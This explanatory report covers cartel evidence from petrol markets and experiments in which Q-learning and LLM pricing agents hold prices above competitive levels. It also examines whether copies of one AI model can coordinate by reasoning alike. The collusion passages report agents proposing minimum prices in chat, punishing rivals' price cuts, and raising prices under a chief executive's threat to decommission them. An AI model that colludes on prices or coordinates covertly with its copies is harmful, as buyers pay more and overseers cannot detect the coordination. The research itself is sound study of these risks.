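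After about five years, the retailers settled on a new pattern that raised margins by roughly 30%, and Byrne said it was still in use. *Negotiating Coordination*, a paper on this transition, argues that the price wars also gave firms information about which arrangement each would accept. The Québec cartel had negotiated the same kind of delay by telephone. Byrne thinks the Perth retailers settled faster because their once-a-day rule left no hours of delay to negotiate.

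### Cases that leave no file

Petrol is unusual in how much anyone can learn about its prices. For most industries, the evidence on collusion comes from prosecuted cartels, which are not a random sample of all collusion. As Fonseca and Normann point out, an industry enters that sample only if its firms chose to form a cartel, an authority detected it and prosecutors brought a case. Each step shapes the sample:

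- Firms that do well enough in silence are missing, so talk looks more necessary than it is for sellers in general.
- Cartels that last have more time to get caught. If authorities catch 15% of active cartels each year, they will catch 28% of those that would otherwise last two years and 80% of those that would last ten. Cartels then look more durable than they are.
- Prosecutors may need a cartel that worked. *The Retail Gasoline Price-Fixing Cartel in Québec*, whose author was an expert witness in the case, explains that before 2010 Canadian law required proof that a cartel had unduly lessened competition. An unsuccessful cartel was not a crime.

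All three biases make explicit cartels look stronger or steadier compared with tacit schemes. At least one bias works the other way, because a cartel whose members quarrel may be more likely to have an informer.

Successful tacit schemes never enter this sample, and prices alone may not identify them. In Clark and Houde's study, for example, 38 stations in 29 towns with price patterns similar to the cartel's earned slightly higher margins than the cartel's stations before the warrants. These stations may have belonged to cartels that the Bureau never pursued, which some recorded calls hint at, or they may have coordinated without talking. Their margins fell by about a cent after the warrants, which fits either explanation, since sellers that had never talked to each other might still have wanted to avoid attention.

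Perth is a selected case too. Byrne and de Roos could study it because the state published every price, which also made it easy for sellers to watch each other. In markets without such records, attempts at tacit coordination would have gone unnoticed whether they failed or succeeded. The Perth case therefore can't show how common lasting tacit coordination is.

Some tacit schemes seem to last. Unless the firms were secretly talking, several large chains kept up a profitable pattern for almost five years of recorded prices, including more than two after the leader had stepped back. They had more trouble earlier, while they still disagreed about which day to use. Fonseca and Normann's groups of four showed a similar pattern. They hardly ever reached a high price without talking, but groups that had already reached one by talking kept much of it for another 24 rounds. Silence seems to be a bigger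 obstacle to starting a scheme than to keeping one going, at least where sellers can see each other's prices.

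## AI pricing agents with and without messages

BP took more than three years to teach its rivals in Perth when to raise prices. A pricing program can play millions of simulated rounds before it sets a real price, so it might learn to coordinate by trial and error in cases where people would have to talk.

### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello tested this idea in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), using an older AI technique known as Q-learning. A Q-learning seller keeps a table with a row for each combination of prices that the sellers could have charged in the last round, and a column for each price it could charge now. Each cell contains Q, an estimate of all the profit that will follow from that choice. After every round, the program updates the cell it has just used:

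new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit in this round + δ × highest Q in the next round's row)

The learning rate α determines how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ is the discount factor. The seller begins by trying many prices at random and gradually settles on those with the highest Q. The program contains no reference to collusion, but because each row records the rival's last price, the seller can learn to respond differently to a high price than to a price cut.

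Two of these sellers, unable to communicate, learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also learned to punish a price cut by temporarily lowering their own prices before returning to the high price. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment directly. They copied a market in the middle of a game, made one seller in the copy cut its price for one round, and compared the rival's next moves in the copy and the original. In the next round, the rival lowered its price by 1.3 times as much as the first seller had, and the first seller lost money by cutting its price. Without this intervention, the sellers kept prices at a strength of 0.73.

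Tran and Yu's Q-learners needed millions of rounds to reach that result. If a firm set one price a day, a million rounds would take about 2,700 years, so it would have to train the program in a simulation and hope that its real market behaves the same way. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, list the long training and the ease with which a rival can exploit such programs among the main barriers to using them.

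Other critics doubt that the high prices are collusion at all. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews their work. Den Boer and colleagues, and separately Abada and Lambin, showed that sellers can get stuck at high prices because they explored too little. Asker and colleagues found that whether the market becomes competitive can depend on whether a seller's program is designed to learn only from the price it charged or also to calculate what other prices would have earned.

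Tran and Yu found high profits without any threat of punishment. They simulated a financial market in which two Q-learners had private information about an asset and would jointly earn more by trading less aggressively. The programs held back almost as much as a cartel would, going 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. Yet when the experimenters forced one of them to trade more aggressively, it gained and the other did not react. Random noise had made aggressive orders look bad during learning, so the programs had stopped trying them. Q-learning did produce punishment in the pricing game, so the critics seem to be right about some markets and wrong about others.

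The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. As Lee reports, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins in local markets with two firms rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software merely forecast demand better, a lone adopter should have gained too. This suggests that the programs weakened competition between the stations. The finding doesn't establish whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or only reacted to each other too quickly for a cut to win many customers.

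### Two language models that see only prices

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can set prices without training in the market. Fish and colleagues put two of them in Calvano and colleagues' market. They first reported the experiment in 2024 and last updated their paper in August 2026.

The two sellers offer similar but not identical products that cost 1 to make. The competitive price is 1.47, and the price that maximizes their joint profit is 1.92. A price cut hurts the rival less here than in Fonseca and Normann's student markets, where the cheapest seller took every customer. If both sellers charge 1.92 and one cuts to 1.82, its profit in that round rises by 13% and its rival's falls by 15%, according to the demand formula.

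In each of 300 rounds, an agent receives the production cost, a rough ceiling for the price, and a record of the last 100 rounds with both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit. It also receives its notes from the previous round, because an LLM keeps no memory between calls. It then explains its reasoning, rewrites its notes and sets a price. The instructions tell it to maximise long-run profit. They don't mention collusion or retaliation, explain how demand works, or reveal that the rival is also an AI.

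Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each on GPT-4. One version repeated that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The other reminded it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Pairs of agents charged more than the competitive price under both versions, but those with the first version charged much more, sometimes above the price that maximizes joint profit, and their profits came close to a monopolist's. Agents with the first version already had the information in the reminder, since they answered yes 20 times out of 20 when the experimenters asked whether undercutting usually wins sales.

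A third version kept the reminder about undercutting and also told the agents to prefer early profit to late profit. In theory, this should have lowered prices, but they hardly changed. Fish and colleagues suggest that mentioning the future, even to play it down, may have led the model to write more about it. The agents' plans did express concern about price wars 1.8 times as often as under the second version.

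In February 2026, Fish and colleagues also ran 21 markets with GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions. The table gives results for the last 50 rounds, for which they report exact averages.

| Model and instructions | Average price | Strength | Share of the extra profit a monopolist would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reminder about undercutting | 1.69 | 0.49 | 55% |
| GPT-4, reminder and preference for early profit | 1.69 | 0.48 | 52% |
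| GPT-5.2, no reminder | 1.79 | 0.71 | 43% |

GPT-5.2 charged more but captured less of the possible profit. Its median price was only 1.72, so a few runs with very high prices probably raised the average price and lowered the average profit. Pairs of students who couldn't talk reached a strength of about 0.5 in Fonseca and Normann's markets and 0.31 in Harrington and colleagues'. Two silent LLM agents therefore seem to do at least as well as two silent people, though the markets differ.

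### What the agents expect after a price cut

Fish and colleagues looked for signs that the agents kept prices up because they expected a price war. They split the agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

An agent's written plan may not influence the price it then sets, so the experimenters also changed the plans. They rewound each run to an early round, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by an average of 0.039. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, the price fell by 0.038. Deleting the other notes can't explain both a rise and a fall, so the inserted sentences must have affected the price. But 0.039 is less than a tenth of the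 gap between the competitive and joint-profit prices, which leaves most of the overcharge unexplained.

The agents may also have retaliated against each other. When one agent changed its price by 10 cents, the other moved its price in the same direction in the next round, by about 1 cent under the first version of the instructions and by 0.2 cents under the version with the reminder. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

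Tran and Yu object that prices also move together without punishment. In this market, a firm that cares only about current profit would match 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut, because a lower price becomes its best reply. They also found a similar statistical pattern with an LLM agent instructed to consider only the current round. Compared with the 29% to 44% benchmark, a 1-cent reaction to a 10-cent cut looks weak.

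A test with forced price cuts in Fish and colleagues' set-up found one LLM that punishes a rival for cutting its price. GPT-5.2 matched a 10% price cut in full, whereas a firm maximising current profit would have followed only 37% of it. None of the other eight prompted pricing agents in the study went beyond that firm's response for strategic reasons. GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some of the open models also wrote about them, in up to 16% of responses, but never retaliated, so what an agent writes is a poor guide to what it will do.

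The ability to punish did not guarantee high prices. GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of Tran and Yu's eight sessions, and its average profit was not reliably above the competitive level. Those sessions were much shorter than Fish and colleagues' runs, and two ended after 100 rounds with prices still falling. With so few sessions, the two studies' results may differ less than they appear to.

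Some high prices apparently come from a bias toward particular numbers. Using their own instructions, Tran and Yu tested seven agents by multiplying every price and cost by ten. This doesn't change the incentives, but it shifted the relative prices of six of the agents. Tran and Yu also trained a very small LLM against a rival that copied its last price, and it learned to charge about the joint-profit price. When two copies of it competed, both charged twice their cost and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. These prices resembled a cartel's, but neither copy reacted to a 10% price cut, so undercutting would have been profitable.

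### Silent agents in other markets

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a 2026 study, two patient LLM agents settled at an average price of $1.80 in all ten runs, after about 195 rounds. By contrast, when the consulting firm Keystone tested GPT-4o and o3-mini in a market with Fish and colleagues' demand model, prices eventually fell to the competitive level. Keystone ran the agents for 3,000 rounds, ten times as long as Fish and colleagues did. It describes its results as small in scale, with eight runs per model, but they raise the possibility that some high prices are a temporary stage in the agents' search. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), an older open model, Llama-3.3-70B, set lower prices against itself than human participants did against each other.

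Without messages, some AI agents earned well above competitive profits in markets with four sellers, where students had almost completely failed to do so. Lee used the same kind of demand as Fish and colleagues, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a joint-profit price of 2.05, and ran 20 markets of 200 rounds for each model. The agents used the providers' cheapest models, set to reason as little as possible. Four Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit a monopolist would earn, four Gemini sellers 72%, and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers captured none of it, because their prices drifted above the joint-profit level and never settled.

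Fonseca and Normann's silent groups of four reached a strength of only 0.06. Part of the difference must come from the market. In Lee's example, a seller that cuts from 2.05 to 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, and its rivals still earn 0.08 each. If competition at 0.08 per round follows, keeping to the high price pays when δ is at least

(0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08) ≈ 0.54,

compared with 0.75 for four sellers in Fonseca and Normann's market. A failed attempt to raise prices also costs less when a seller keeps some of its customers. Nobody has reported how four people would do in Lee's market, so it's unclear how much of the gap to put down to the agents.

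### An auction in which messages raised prices but not profits

The experiments above did not let sellers talk to each other. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared the same market with and without messages between sellers. Five sellers and five buyers, all running on GPT-4.1, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. Each round, sellers named asking prices and buyers named bids. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and a pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Each agent could trade at most one lot per round.

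In half the sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the others. The instructions did not suggest a use for the messages.

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | $87.71 | $90.52 |
| 95% confidence interval | $86.18 to $89.69 | $88.06 to $92.87 |
| Sellers' total profit | $613 | $451 |
| 95% confidence interval | $385 to $919 | $381 to $521 |

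Sellers who could send messages consistently asked for more than $90, which Agrawal and colleagues treat as the competitive price, and their asking prices became more alike over the session. Sellers without messages stopped asking for more than $90 after the first ten rounds, although their notes still showed some inclination to cooperate. Their higher prices in those early rounds may be partly due to the set-up, because the experimenters opened each session with random asking prices between $95 and $100.

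The sellers with messages earned less because they sold less. Dividing total profit by the average profit per lot suggests that they sold roughly 43 of a possible 150 lots, compared with 79 for the sellers without messages. The sellers with messages did better towards the end, when more of their high asking prices resulted in profit. There were only ten sessions of each kind and the confidence intervals overlap, so neither the rise in the trade price nor the fall in profit is certain.

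A threat from management raised prices more than the messages did. In another set of sessions with messages, the sellers also read a note from their chief executive threatening to decommission them if they didn't maintain healthy margins. The average trade price rose to $96.26, almost $6 more than without the note, whereas the message channel had added less than $3.

### Why the duopoly and the auction differ

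Agents that exchanged no messages held prices well above the competitive level in Fish and colleagues' study but not in Agrawal and colleagues' study. The two markets differ in so many ways that the results need not conflict.

Messages probably failed to raise profits in the auction mainly because of the buyers. In the duopoly, a formula sets how much customers buy at each price, so customers can't bargain or wait for a better offer. The auction's buyers were LLM agents instructed to maximise their own profit, and they could refuse to pay. The sellers could use messages to agree on asking prices, but they couldn't make the buyers accept them.

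The benchmark is also more arbitrary in the auction. Five buyers are willing to pay $100 and five sellers are willing to accept $80, so any price in between lets everyone trade, and no seller needs to take another's customer. Agrawal and colleagues chose $90 because it splits the gain evenly. A price of $87.71 could therefore mean that the buyers bargained well, and it is weaker evidence of competition among the sellers than a similar shortfall would be in the duopoly.

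The number of sellers and the length of the auction may matter more for the silent sellers. The auction has five sellers instead of two, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that adding sellers broke up high prices, although Lee's results for Claude and Gemini show that some larger groups can still coordinate. The auction also lasted 30 rounds, and its agents knew which round would be the last, so they had less future profit to protect. In a duopoly in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, the agents tried different prices for the first 75 rounds before they began to converge.

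Finally, the duopoly agents saw 100 rounds of prices, while the auction agents saw five rounds of bids and asking prices, plus past trades and their own notes. Neither team varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement.

### Switching messages on in a duopoly

Two sellers facing a demand formula provide a cleaner test of messages, because the buyers can't hold out for lower prices. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026), two researchers at Brazil's competition authority, tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, in such a market. The competitive price was 6, and the price that maximized joint profit was 8. The agents saw the last 20 rounds of prices and profits, and in some runs they could also talk to each other before setting prices. The table compares agents with the same instructions, which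 encouraged them to explore prices actively.

| Model and language | Median prices without talk | Median prices with talk | Average profit per seller without talk | Average profit per seller with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | 7.30 and 7.30 | 6.79 and 6.82 | 3,371 | 3,085 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | 8.30 and 8.30 | 4.95 and 5.44 | 3,557 | 2,729 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | 7.01 and 8.90 | 7.02 and 7.21 | 3,311 | 3,099 |

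In all three cases, the sellers earned less when they could talk. Under the demand formula, each seller earns 3,200 at the competitive price and 3,600 at the price that maximizes joint profit, so the sellers who could talk did worse than if they had competed. Neves and Bussmann report representative runs rather than averages, and LLM agents vary a lot from run to run. The table therefore provides weak evidence that talk lowers prices and none that talk raises them.

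The talk may have achieved so little because the Gemini agents often brought up collusion but rarely committed to a price level. One pair agreed to raise prices by 5 to 10 cents in the next round but allowed exceptions. In another conversation, an agent wrote that "explicit collusion is off the table" and proposed sharing strategies instead. Neves and Bussmann think this caution explains why prices took about 150 rounds to converge. The German students who feared a fine also resorted to hints, which didn't raise their prices either. The Gemini agents faced no fine, so their vagueness may come from training that discourages them from discussing illegal agreements.

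Other LLM agents have colluded much more explicitly. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an eight-round auction with three buyers, three sellers and an optional chat. Models from many developers proposed minimum prices and took turns winning, although nothing in their instructions suggested it. Another LLM rated the conversations for illegality from 0 to 10. The share of games with a score of 7 or more ranged from 19% for one version of Grok 3 to 75% for Grok 4. The post doesn't compare prices with those in a market without chat, so it shows that the agents would form cartels but not that the cartels affected prices. Fish and colleagues also mention a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which LLM agents used the available channels to collude.

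Wu and colleagues (2024), whom Agrawal and colleagues cite, found that their LLM sellers settled on much higher prices when they could communicate. This differs from the Brazilian results, possibly because the studies used different models and instructions.

Tran and Yu let two traders in their financial market, both running on the small open model Qwen3-8B, send one message each per period. Between 79% and 84% of the messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and neither trader responded when the other deviated. Cooper and Kühn's students had also found that an agreement without a credible punishment encourages cheating.

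### An AI repeat of the texting experiment

The dataset *Bertrand_AI* (Lee, 2026) could allow a much closer comparison with people. It comes from a repeat, with AI sellers, of Lee and Hoffman's experiment, in which groups of three people sustained high prices only if they could text before every round. The AI version has six communication conditions. Each condition has 20 groups whose three sellers run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 20 groups whose sellers all run on Gemini. The files contain 30 rounds of prices for each of the 240 groups, every chat message and a one-sentence reason for every price.

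The dataset's description includes no findings, and Lee doesn't appear to have published any separately. The description also dates the data to March and April 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lee published the dataset in May 2026, so the year is probably a mistake. Anyone could use the files to check whether the same holds for AI sellers, or whether one conversation is enough for them.

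### How much of the human gap appears

In Fonseca and Normann's markets, a chat window raised the strength of coordination from 0.50 to 0.94 for two people and from 0.06 to 0.81 for four. No LLM experiment described here shows an increase that large in a market. In Agrawal and colleagues' auction, messages raised the average trade price by $2.81, though the sellers could have asked for $10 more than the competitive price. In the Brazilian duopoly, prices mostly fell when the agents could exchange messages.

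The gap does appear in a simpler game. Madmoun and Lahlou (2026), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four LLM agents play a Stag Hunt, in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone loses out. Cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 48.3% when each agent could send a single word. Players in a Stag Hunt only have to settle on the same plan, because nobody gains by cheating once the others cooperate. Sellers are also tempted to undercut each other, and a word or two may not help with that. Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, tested short messages in a game that includes this temptation, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They found that the messages made small LLMs' strategies more stable, though a more stable strategy is not necessarily a more cooperative one.

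The smaller gap in markets could mean that LLM agents don't need to communicate, which fits Lee's Claude and Gemini groups. They captured most of a monopolist's extra profit without messages. It could also mean that the agents in these experiments communicated badly, since they hedged, made no threats or asked for more than buyers would pay. The market experiments that compared agents with and without messages mostly used models well behind the best ones of late 2026. Among the prompted pricing agents that Tran and Yu tested, the only one that punished price cuts was also among the most capable, so newer models might use messages more effectively.

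Repeating Fonseca and Normann's market experiment with current models, using two to eight sellers and a chat window that opens halfway through, would help to separate the two explanations. Until someone does this, the case for keeping sellers from talking is weaker for LLM agents than for people, because prices without communication reliably fell to the competitive level among four students but not among four copies of Claude.

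## Whether copies of one AI model can coordinate by reasoning alike

Unlike four students, four copies of Claude run on the same trained network, so reasoning that leads one of them to keep its price high may lead the other three to do so as well. Same-model agents are AI agents that run on one underlying model, though their instructions and information may differ. Correlated choice means that two agents tend to choose the same action because they decide in the same way, with neither influencing the other. If correlated choice is strong enough, sellers could keep prices high without the reassurance that people get from talking. They might not even need the threat of punishment, in which case they could keep prices high in a market that lasts a single round.

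### Treating one's own choice as evidence

Suppose A and B each choose once between a high price and undercutting, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. The table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B keeps a high price | B undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps a high price | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A undercuts | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller earns more by undercutting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both keep the high price (3 each) than if they both undercut (1 each). Keeping the high price is called cooperating, and undercutting defecting.

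Now suppose A knows that B decides as it does, so that B makes the same choice as A with probability p, whichever choice that is. A's expected payoffs are then

- high price: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p
- undercutting: 1p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

The high price has the higher expected payoff when 3p > 5 − 4p, or p > 5/7 (about 0.71). If B is an exact copy of A, p is 1, so A can expect 3 from the high price and 1 from undercutting. A can't control B's choice, but its own choice is evidence of B's, and on this argument A should take that evidence into account.

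The same calculation applies to the pricing game in which the cheapest of n sellers gets every customer. Suppose, for simplicity, that A's rivals always move together and make the same choice as A with probability p. A high price earns A its share of the joint profit, π/n, if the rivals also price high, and nothing otherwise. Undercutting earns A nearly all of π if the rivals price high, and almost nothing if they undercut too. So the high price is better when p/n > 1 − p, or p > n/(n + 1). This threshold is 0.67 for two sellers, 0.80 for four and 0.89 for eight.

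People would be unable to reach the higher thresholds. If seven rivals each independently matched A with probability 0.95, all seven would match only 70% of the time. Copies of one model might match or fail to match as a group, in which case adding sellers would matter much less.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1983), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, tried the dilemma on twenty friends, using these payoffs in dollars. Each friend made one choice, which applied to their games with all nineteen others. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each.

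Hofstadter thought the fourteen had reasoned badly. He called thinkers superrational if they take into account that other rational thinkers will reach the same conclusion. *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the central step of his argument, that if reasoning leads him to cooperate, "it will guide everyone to say C". He added that this involves no mysterious causation, only the belief that reasoning works the same way in everyone who does it properly. That belief is easier to hold about two copies of the same program than about his twenty friends, whose choices did not bear it out.

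In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) had already connected the dilemma to a puzzle about prediction. In Newcomb's problem, you receive a closed box and can also take a thousand dollars from an open one. The closed box contains a million dollars if someone predicted that you would leave the thousand, and is otherwise empty. In Lewis's version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million only if the other declines the thousand. Lewis pointed out that one way to predict your choice is to put a replica of you in the same situation and watch it, and that your fellow prisoner could be that replica.

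Lewis showed that declining the thousand has the higher expected value even if the replica is only slightly more reliable than chance. Its average reliability must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, so the threshold here is 0.5005. The threshold in A and B's game is much higher because the temptation to undercut is large compared with what they gain by cooperating. Lewis also noted that partners may be alike because they share the same irrational tendencies, which makes each just as good a guide to the other. This matters for AI agents because copies of a model share its quirks as well as its better reasoning.

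### Why likeness may be no reason to cooperate

Lewis would have taken the thousand dollars. His choice can't affect whether his partner declines, so taking the money leaves him a thousand dollars better off either way. This reasoning follows causal decision theory, which holds that an agent should compare only the effects of its actions. In A and B's game, let q be the probability that B keeps its price high. A's expected payoff is 3q from keeping its price high and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q from undercutting, so undercutting is better by 1 + q, whatever q is. If B is a copy of A, q will probably be low when A undercuts, but A's undercutting doesn't cause it to be low.

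One objection is that cooperators end up richer. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, accepts this, but answers that people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem never had the option of a million, because the riches were reserved for people who would choose irrationally. Leslie (1991) finds this hard to accept in the case of an exact double. Leslie argues that if your double in another half of the universe must do whatever you do, you can have a bird killed there by throwing a stone here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it is as good as real causation for getting things done.

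Philosophers have not settled this, but a firm that deploys AI agents can avoid the dispute. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) moves the decision from the agents to the people who choose them. Two principals each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma. Before acting, each program receives a number for how different the two programs are. A principal who submits a less cooperative program changes that number, which changes what the other program does. This is ordinary causal influence, so Lewis would not object to it.

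In their simplest example, cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1. Each principal chooses a threshold for its program. The program perceives a difference equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and it cooperates if that difference is no greater than its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose one principal lowers its threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so its own program cooperates only if the noise is below 0.8, and the other program only if the noise is below 0.9. The principal gains 0.2 × 1 from defecting more often but loses 0.1 × 3 because the other program cooperates less, so it does better to keep its threshold at 1.

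Mutual defection is also stable in this game, and programs that learn by trial and error tend to end up there. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated version, with each network repeatedly adjusting to the other. All 26 runs ended in mutual defection. Cooperating only with similar programs benefits a program only if the other already does the same, so neither network gained by starting. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. The networks cooperated almost fully after this stage, but partly unlearned it when they were then trained against each other. Partial cooperation was the final outcome in 26 of these runs, and the average payoff across all 28 was a little over halfway from full defection to full cooperation.

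The theory therefore supports the possibility of cooperation among similar agents, but it doesn't suggest that it will happen by itself.

### What the agents would need

For same-model agents to keep prices high through correlated choice alone, several things have to be true at once:

- They are similar in the decision that matters. Two agents with the same writing style might still set different prices.
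- They know they are similar. The instructions that Fish and colleagues gave their pricing agents did not reveal that the rival was an AI, so knowledge of facing a copy is an unlikely source of those high prices.
- Their decision rule uses that knowledge. An agent that reasons as Lewis did will undercut a perfect copy.
- They have the same relevant information, or can work out what the other one sees.
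- They can take different roles, if the scheme needs them to.

Similarity also doesn't determine which price the agents choose. Llama-3.3-70B set low prices when competing against itself, which suggests that copies can share a tendency to undercut.

Experiments usually measure how often two agents agree, which makes it easy to confuse similarity with knowledge of it. A high rate of agreement is not enough for the 5/7 argument. Suppose every copy of a model keeps its price high 90% of the time, and each copy's choice is a separate random draw. Two copies make the same choice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), which is well above 5/7. But if A has this information about the model, its own choice is no further evidence about B's, because B keeps a high price 90% of the time whatever A does. A's expected payoff is 2.7 from keeping its price high and 4.6 from undercutting.

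Now suppose A is unsure what kind of model it is, and thinks copies are equally likely to keep a high price 90% of the time or only 10% of the time. The copies again agree 82% of the time, but now A can learn something about B from its own choice. B keeps its price high with probability 0.82 if A does, and 0.18 if A undercuts. The expected payoffs become 2.46 for the high price and 1.72 for undercutting. An experimenter who saw only the 82% could not tell the two situations apart. In the first, the copies share a habit that can keep prices high as long as no copy thinks about it. In the second, a copy that thinks about it has a reason to cooperate, at least if it rejects Lewis's objection.

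### Different information and different roles

Two copies that work for different firms have different information. Each knows its own firm's sales and costs but may not know the other's. In *Similarity of Information in Games*, Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026) propose a measure of similarity based on what each player believes about the other's information, given its own. They argue that these beliefs are what matters in a game and that the usual measures don't capture them. In standard coordination games with two actions, they find that greater similarity in this sense is necessary and sufficient for players to adopt the same strategy.

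A rough calculation shows how often A and B need to see the same data. Suppose that two copies always make the same choice when they see the same data, and that otherwise A can predict B's choice no better than a coin toss. If they see the same data in a share s of cases, they match with probability s + (1 − s)/2. This exceeds the required 5/7 when s is above 3/7, or about 43%. The copies therefore don't need to see the same data every time, but if they mostly look at private sales figures, s could easily be too low.

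Similarity makes it harder, though, for copies to take different roles. If sellers take turns being the cheapest, one of them has to go first. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) proves that two users who deploy the same deterministic algorithm with the same input get the best possible result in a game that rewards matching and the worst possible result in a game that rewards differing. Two sellers who did this would both go first or both wait.

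Hofstadter illustrated the same difficulty with a puzzle in which a trillionaire writes to twenty leading thinkers and offers a billion dollars to whoever sends him a telegram, but pays nothing if he receives more than one. If all twenty reason alike and reach a definite answer, either all of them send a telegram or none do. Their best plan is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if a particular number comes up. Even then, the chance that exactly one of them sends a telegram is 38%.

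If two sellers each flip a coin to decide whether to charge the low price, they would take different roles half the time, so they would need two rounds on average to break the tie. After that, they could alternate by looking at past prices. Real sellers also have different names, costs and histories, any of which could decide who goes first. They still have to settle on the same difference, which is another focal-point problem. Charging a common price avoids these problems, so it suits identical agents best. It is less useful when one seller has to lead a price rise, as BP did in Perth.

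### Do copies find the same answer?

Ballestero and colleagues ran a simple test of matching and differing. They gave 16 LLMs and 301 people twelve open-ended requests, such as naming any city in the world or any color. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others were rewarded for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, or for giving a different one. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer. The figures for the two groups of models are averages across individual models.

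| Partners | No reward for matching | Reward for the same answer | Reward for different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one LLM | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| – the ten reasoning models | 51% | 71% | 17% |
| – the six other models | 70% | 76% | 44% |
| Two different LLMs | 36% | 52% | 8% |

When trying to match, copies of a model succeeded far more often than people did, but they would have agreed most of the time anyway. Copies agreed 58% of the time without being asked to, and a reward for matching added 14 points, compared with 17 for people. The reward's effect on copies may be somewhat larger than 14 points, because only the rewarded models were told to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues gave that instruction without a reward, agreement between copies fell to 45%.

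Some of the extra agreement clearly came from thinking about the partner. The models chose 1 only 6% of the time when asked for any positive number, but 79% of the time when they had to match. The letter "e" went from the fifth most common answer to about half of all answers. Models without step-by-step reasoning mostly gave their habitual answers. Gemma3-27B gave the same answer as its copy 92% of the time without a reward, 92% when it had to match and 93% when it had to differ.

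Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made almost no difference. Compared with the main experiment, where the instructions mentioned only "another LLM", matching rose by 1.7 percentage points and unwanted matching fell by 2.0. The models did write about the copy in their reasoning, and more of them considered choosing at random when they had to differ.

The copies could have differed more often if both had randomized, and more often still if only one had. Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Two copies that both did this agreed 12% of the time. When only one did it and the other simply tried to be different, they agreed 4% of the time, the same rate as people.

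Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players either picked whatever they liked or tried to choose the same option as a partner. An LLM's partner came from the same model family. The score is about 1 if players choose at random and equals the number of options if they all choose the same one.

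| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, picking freely | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, trying to match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, picking freely | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, trying to match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People improved by 0.7 to 1.0 when they tried to match, and the models improved by no more than 0.3. The models again started with a large advantage from habit and added little to it. When Aharon and colleagues mixed model families, the models fell behind people on the Nottingham questions.

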